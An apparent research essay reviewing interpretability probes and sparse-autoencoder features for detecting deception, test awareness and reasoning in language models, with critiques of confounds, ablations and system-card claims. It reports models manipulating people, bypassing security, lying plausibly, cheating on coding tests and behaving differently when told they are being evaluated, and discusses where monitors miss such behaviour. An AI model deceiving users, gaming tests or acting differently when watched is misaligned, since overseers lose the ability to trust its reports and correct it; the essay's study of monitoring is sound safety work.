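The standard probe had learned the benchmark format rather than the writing style. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect on its output.

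*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) treats the paired probe's success as evidence of a genuine signal about context. That conclusion seems too strong, because the probe could have learned to recognise the content of the prompts' sources. Both sets of test prompts came from benchmark datasets, and both sets of ordinary prompts came from one collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, and neither probe classified any of them as a test.

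*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of the same confound between label and source. The researchers tested Qwen3-14B on 250 problems each in deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. A linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but each type came from a different dataset, and a probe for the dataset was also 100% accurate. When the researchers removed whatever the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could linearly predict, the reasoning probe's accuracy fell to chance level, 33.5%.

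Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe's success was entirely due to format. The experiment can't show this, because the datasets and the types of reasoning corresponded one to one, so removing one necessarily removed the other. Given the dataset, the conditional mutual information between any unit and the type of reasoning was zero. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may have removed a genuine signal. Their result therefore means that the probe's 100% accuracy isn't evidence that the model represents types of reasoning, but it leaves open whether the model does.

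SAE features can have similar problems. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text, and took the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active by at least a small effect size, and in the main models 23% to 66% showed a large effect.

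Ma and colleagues asked a language model to guess what each of 248 features detects and to construct counterexamples. The features were among those that had not responded to inserted words. The counterexamples were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that left it nearly inactive. None of the features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

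This is good evidence that being more active on reasoning is not enough to make a feature a reasoning feature. It is less clear how much the score of zero adds, because the search had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a test that every feature fails might also reject a good one. Running the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning would show how strict the test is. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, in which case no single one would pass.

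### The case for imperfect probes

A monitor that raises a hundred false alarms for every correct one can still be very useful if someone reviews the alarms. In the earlier example, the probe flagged 10,094 of a million conversations. A reviewer who read that many conversations at random would expect to find one of the 100 deceptive ones, but reading the flagged conversations would uncover 95. The probe needs very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activity and a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of it.

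Anthropic used features in this way while training Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a summary of the model's system card, describes a pipeline that sampled training transcripts and monitored SAE features for concepts such as deception and test awareness. Another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, reports that the pipeline flagged transcripts in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile, and that this uncovered episodes in which the model manipulated people strategically or bypassed security. People can read the flagged transcripts and judge what happened, so these findings don't depend on whether the features have the right names.

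A probe may also catch cases that a reader would miss. A plausible lie can persuade someone who reads only the model's output, as nearly happened with Fable 5.2. A probe uses the model's internal activity instead, so it is likely to make different mistakes.

Some uses need even less interpretation. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes probes that predict a model's final answer while the model is still writing its reasoning, so that a developer can stop it early. The developer can directly measure how much computation this saves and whether accuracy drops.

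The main risk is that people will trust a probe more than its tests justify. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered their probes promising for monitoring but not good enough as a robust defence. A probe that sends extra conversations to reviewers can only help, apart from the cost of the reviews. If developers use a probe to reduce other checks, its misses matter much more, and so does the evidence that it works where they deploy it.

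### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

Explaining a model's behaviour with a probe requires evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. In the most detailed test of this, Tiwari and colleagues examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and told it to respond deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe, a single direction w in the activity of layer 20, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

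They used an SAE with 16,384 features to break this direction into parts, and ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of each feature's alignment with the probe, where dᵢ is the feature's direction:

cᵢ = w · dᵢ

The second ranking ordered features by how much a small change in their activity would change the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Still, most of the features the probe weights heavily are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

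Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features that were high in both rankings (*shared* features) flipped 13% of answers with a set of 16 and 27% with a set of 54. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model continued to answer "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown. A further comparison used sets of 16 features, with averages over five runs:

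| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, allowing for how active each feature is | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Answer most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something along this direction. But alignment with the direction isn't enough to identify the features responsible, partly because a well-aligned feature may rarely be active. Removing the set of features chosen with activity in mind flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. It also changed the probe's output the most, so the features that matter to the probe and those that matter to the model can overlap.

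The gap between shared and probe-only features is partly a result of selection, because shared features had to affect the answer to be selected. Selection can't explain the whole gap, since the features with the highest sensitivity flipped only 5.4% of answers by themselves. But when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Random features are also a weak control, because most SAE features are inactive on any given input. Features with similar levels of activity, like the random sets Hoang and colleagues used, would have been a fairer comparison.

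It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In one test with 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 of them before any features were removed. Of the 90 answers that flipped after removal, 86 went from "True" to "False". A model following the instruction to lie should answer "False" to a true statement. If the features represented the statement's truth, removing them should have made such a model more likely to answer "True". The flips are easier to explain if the features promote the answer "True". The test is hard to interpret, though, because the model followed the instruction to lie so inconsistently.

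Tiwari and colleagues show that even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the features with the largest weights may not explain that effect. Their study covers mainly one model, one layer and one task, and they do not claim to have found a general mechanism for deception.

### Steering needs a specific effect

If a feature controls a behaviour, changing the feature should affect that behaviour more than an equally large change in a random direction would, and should leave unrelated abilities mostly intact.

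Ma and colleagues strengthened three of their supposed reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, one at a time. Strengthening one of them lowered the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. This large causal effect doesn't show that the feature controls reasoning, because the intervention added twice the feature's highest recorded activity, and a change that large could damage answers in many ways.

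Sahoo and colleagues compared their steering with random directions. They took problems that Qwen3-14B had got wrong and pushed its activity from one type of reasoning towards another. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one (p = 0.286). The experiment used at most 15 problems, so it could easily have missed a real effect. But without the random directions, readers might have taken the 40.0% as evidence that the chosen direction mattered.

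### What system cards report about test awareness

Developers now report internal signs of test awareness when they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model's representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, which is a claim about correlation. The card also says test awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%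 for Opus 5.

This score has a causal definition, which requires that the awareness "shape a substantive choice". Even a careful interpretation of internal readings can't establish this, because the model might have made the same choice without the awareness. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic inhibited representations of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. Other tests showed limited effects. This is evidence that the model uses the representations, but it could use them in two ways. The model may behave better when it represents the situation as a test, in which case it would be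 somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. Or assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also help prevent misuse in real use.

Mowshowitz remarks that the second explanation should not be very difficult to test. One could inhibit the same representations while the model responds to real attempts at misuse. If the model became more cooperative in those cases too, the representations would serve a useful function outside tests.

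Another way to intervene is to change the prompt. peralice added a sentence to a programming task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. This shows that the sentence affected Fable 5.2's behaviour, but not which features were responsible. The sentence may have worked by suggesting that cheating was unwelcome. peralice describes the results as tentative.

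The two kinds of intervention would be more informative together. A researcher could add the sentence and then hold the supposed test-awareness feature at the level it has without the sentence. If the model went back to cheating in about 34% of runs, this would show that the sentence changes behaviour at least partly through the feature. Repeating the test with a sentence that only forbids cheating would help rule out the other explanation. If the feature is specific to test awareness, holding it fixed should not cancel the effect of that second sentence.

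### When a search finds nothing

The claim that a model has *no* representation of deception, or is not aware of a test, is the hardest of the four to support. Low mutual information isn't enough, since even a perfect detector of a rare event has mutual information close to zero with that event. It also isn't enough that a probe doesn't fire, because the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the probe detects deception or test awareness in that setting.

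Suppose that before checking the probe, a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceiving a user. If the probe catches 95% of deceptive cases and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.6%. If it catches only 30% of cases, because the deception takes a form that was not in the training data, a negative result lowers the probability only to 7.3%. Devbunova's paired probe detected every casual test prompt in its own dataset and none of the 920 safety prompts, so its detection rate on the first set would not predict its performance on the second.

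A search through SAE features also misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe that detects when a model has written code to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction contained only 26% of the probe's signal, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing the relevant features flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activity but almost none on the original activity.

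The best support for a claim of absence is a *positive control*, which tests whether the method finds the state in a model known to have it. Researchers can create such models. Hua and colleagues, as Devbunova describes, trained a model to behave differently when it is being tested and found a direction whose removal suppresses this behaviour. If a method finds the state in several such models, and in forms it was not designed for, its failure to find the state in a new model is stronger evidence of absence. Artificial cases may still be easier to detect than natural ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly lists among its limitations that test awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".
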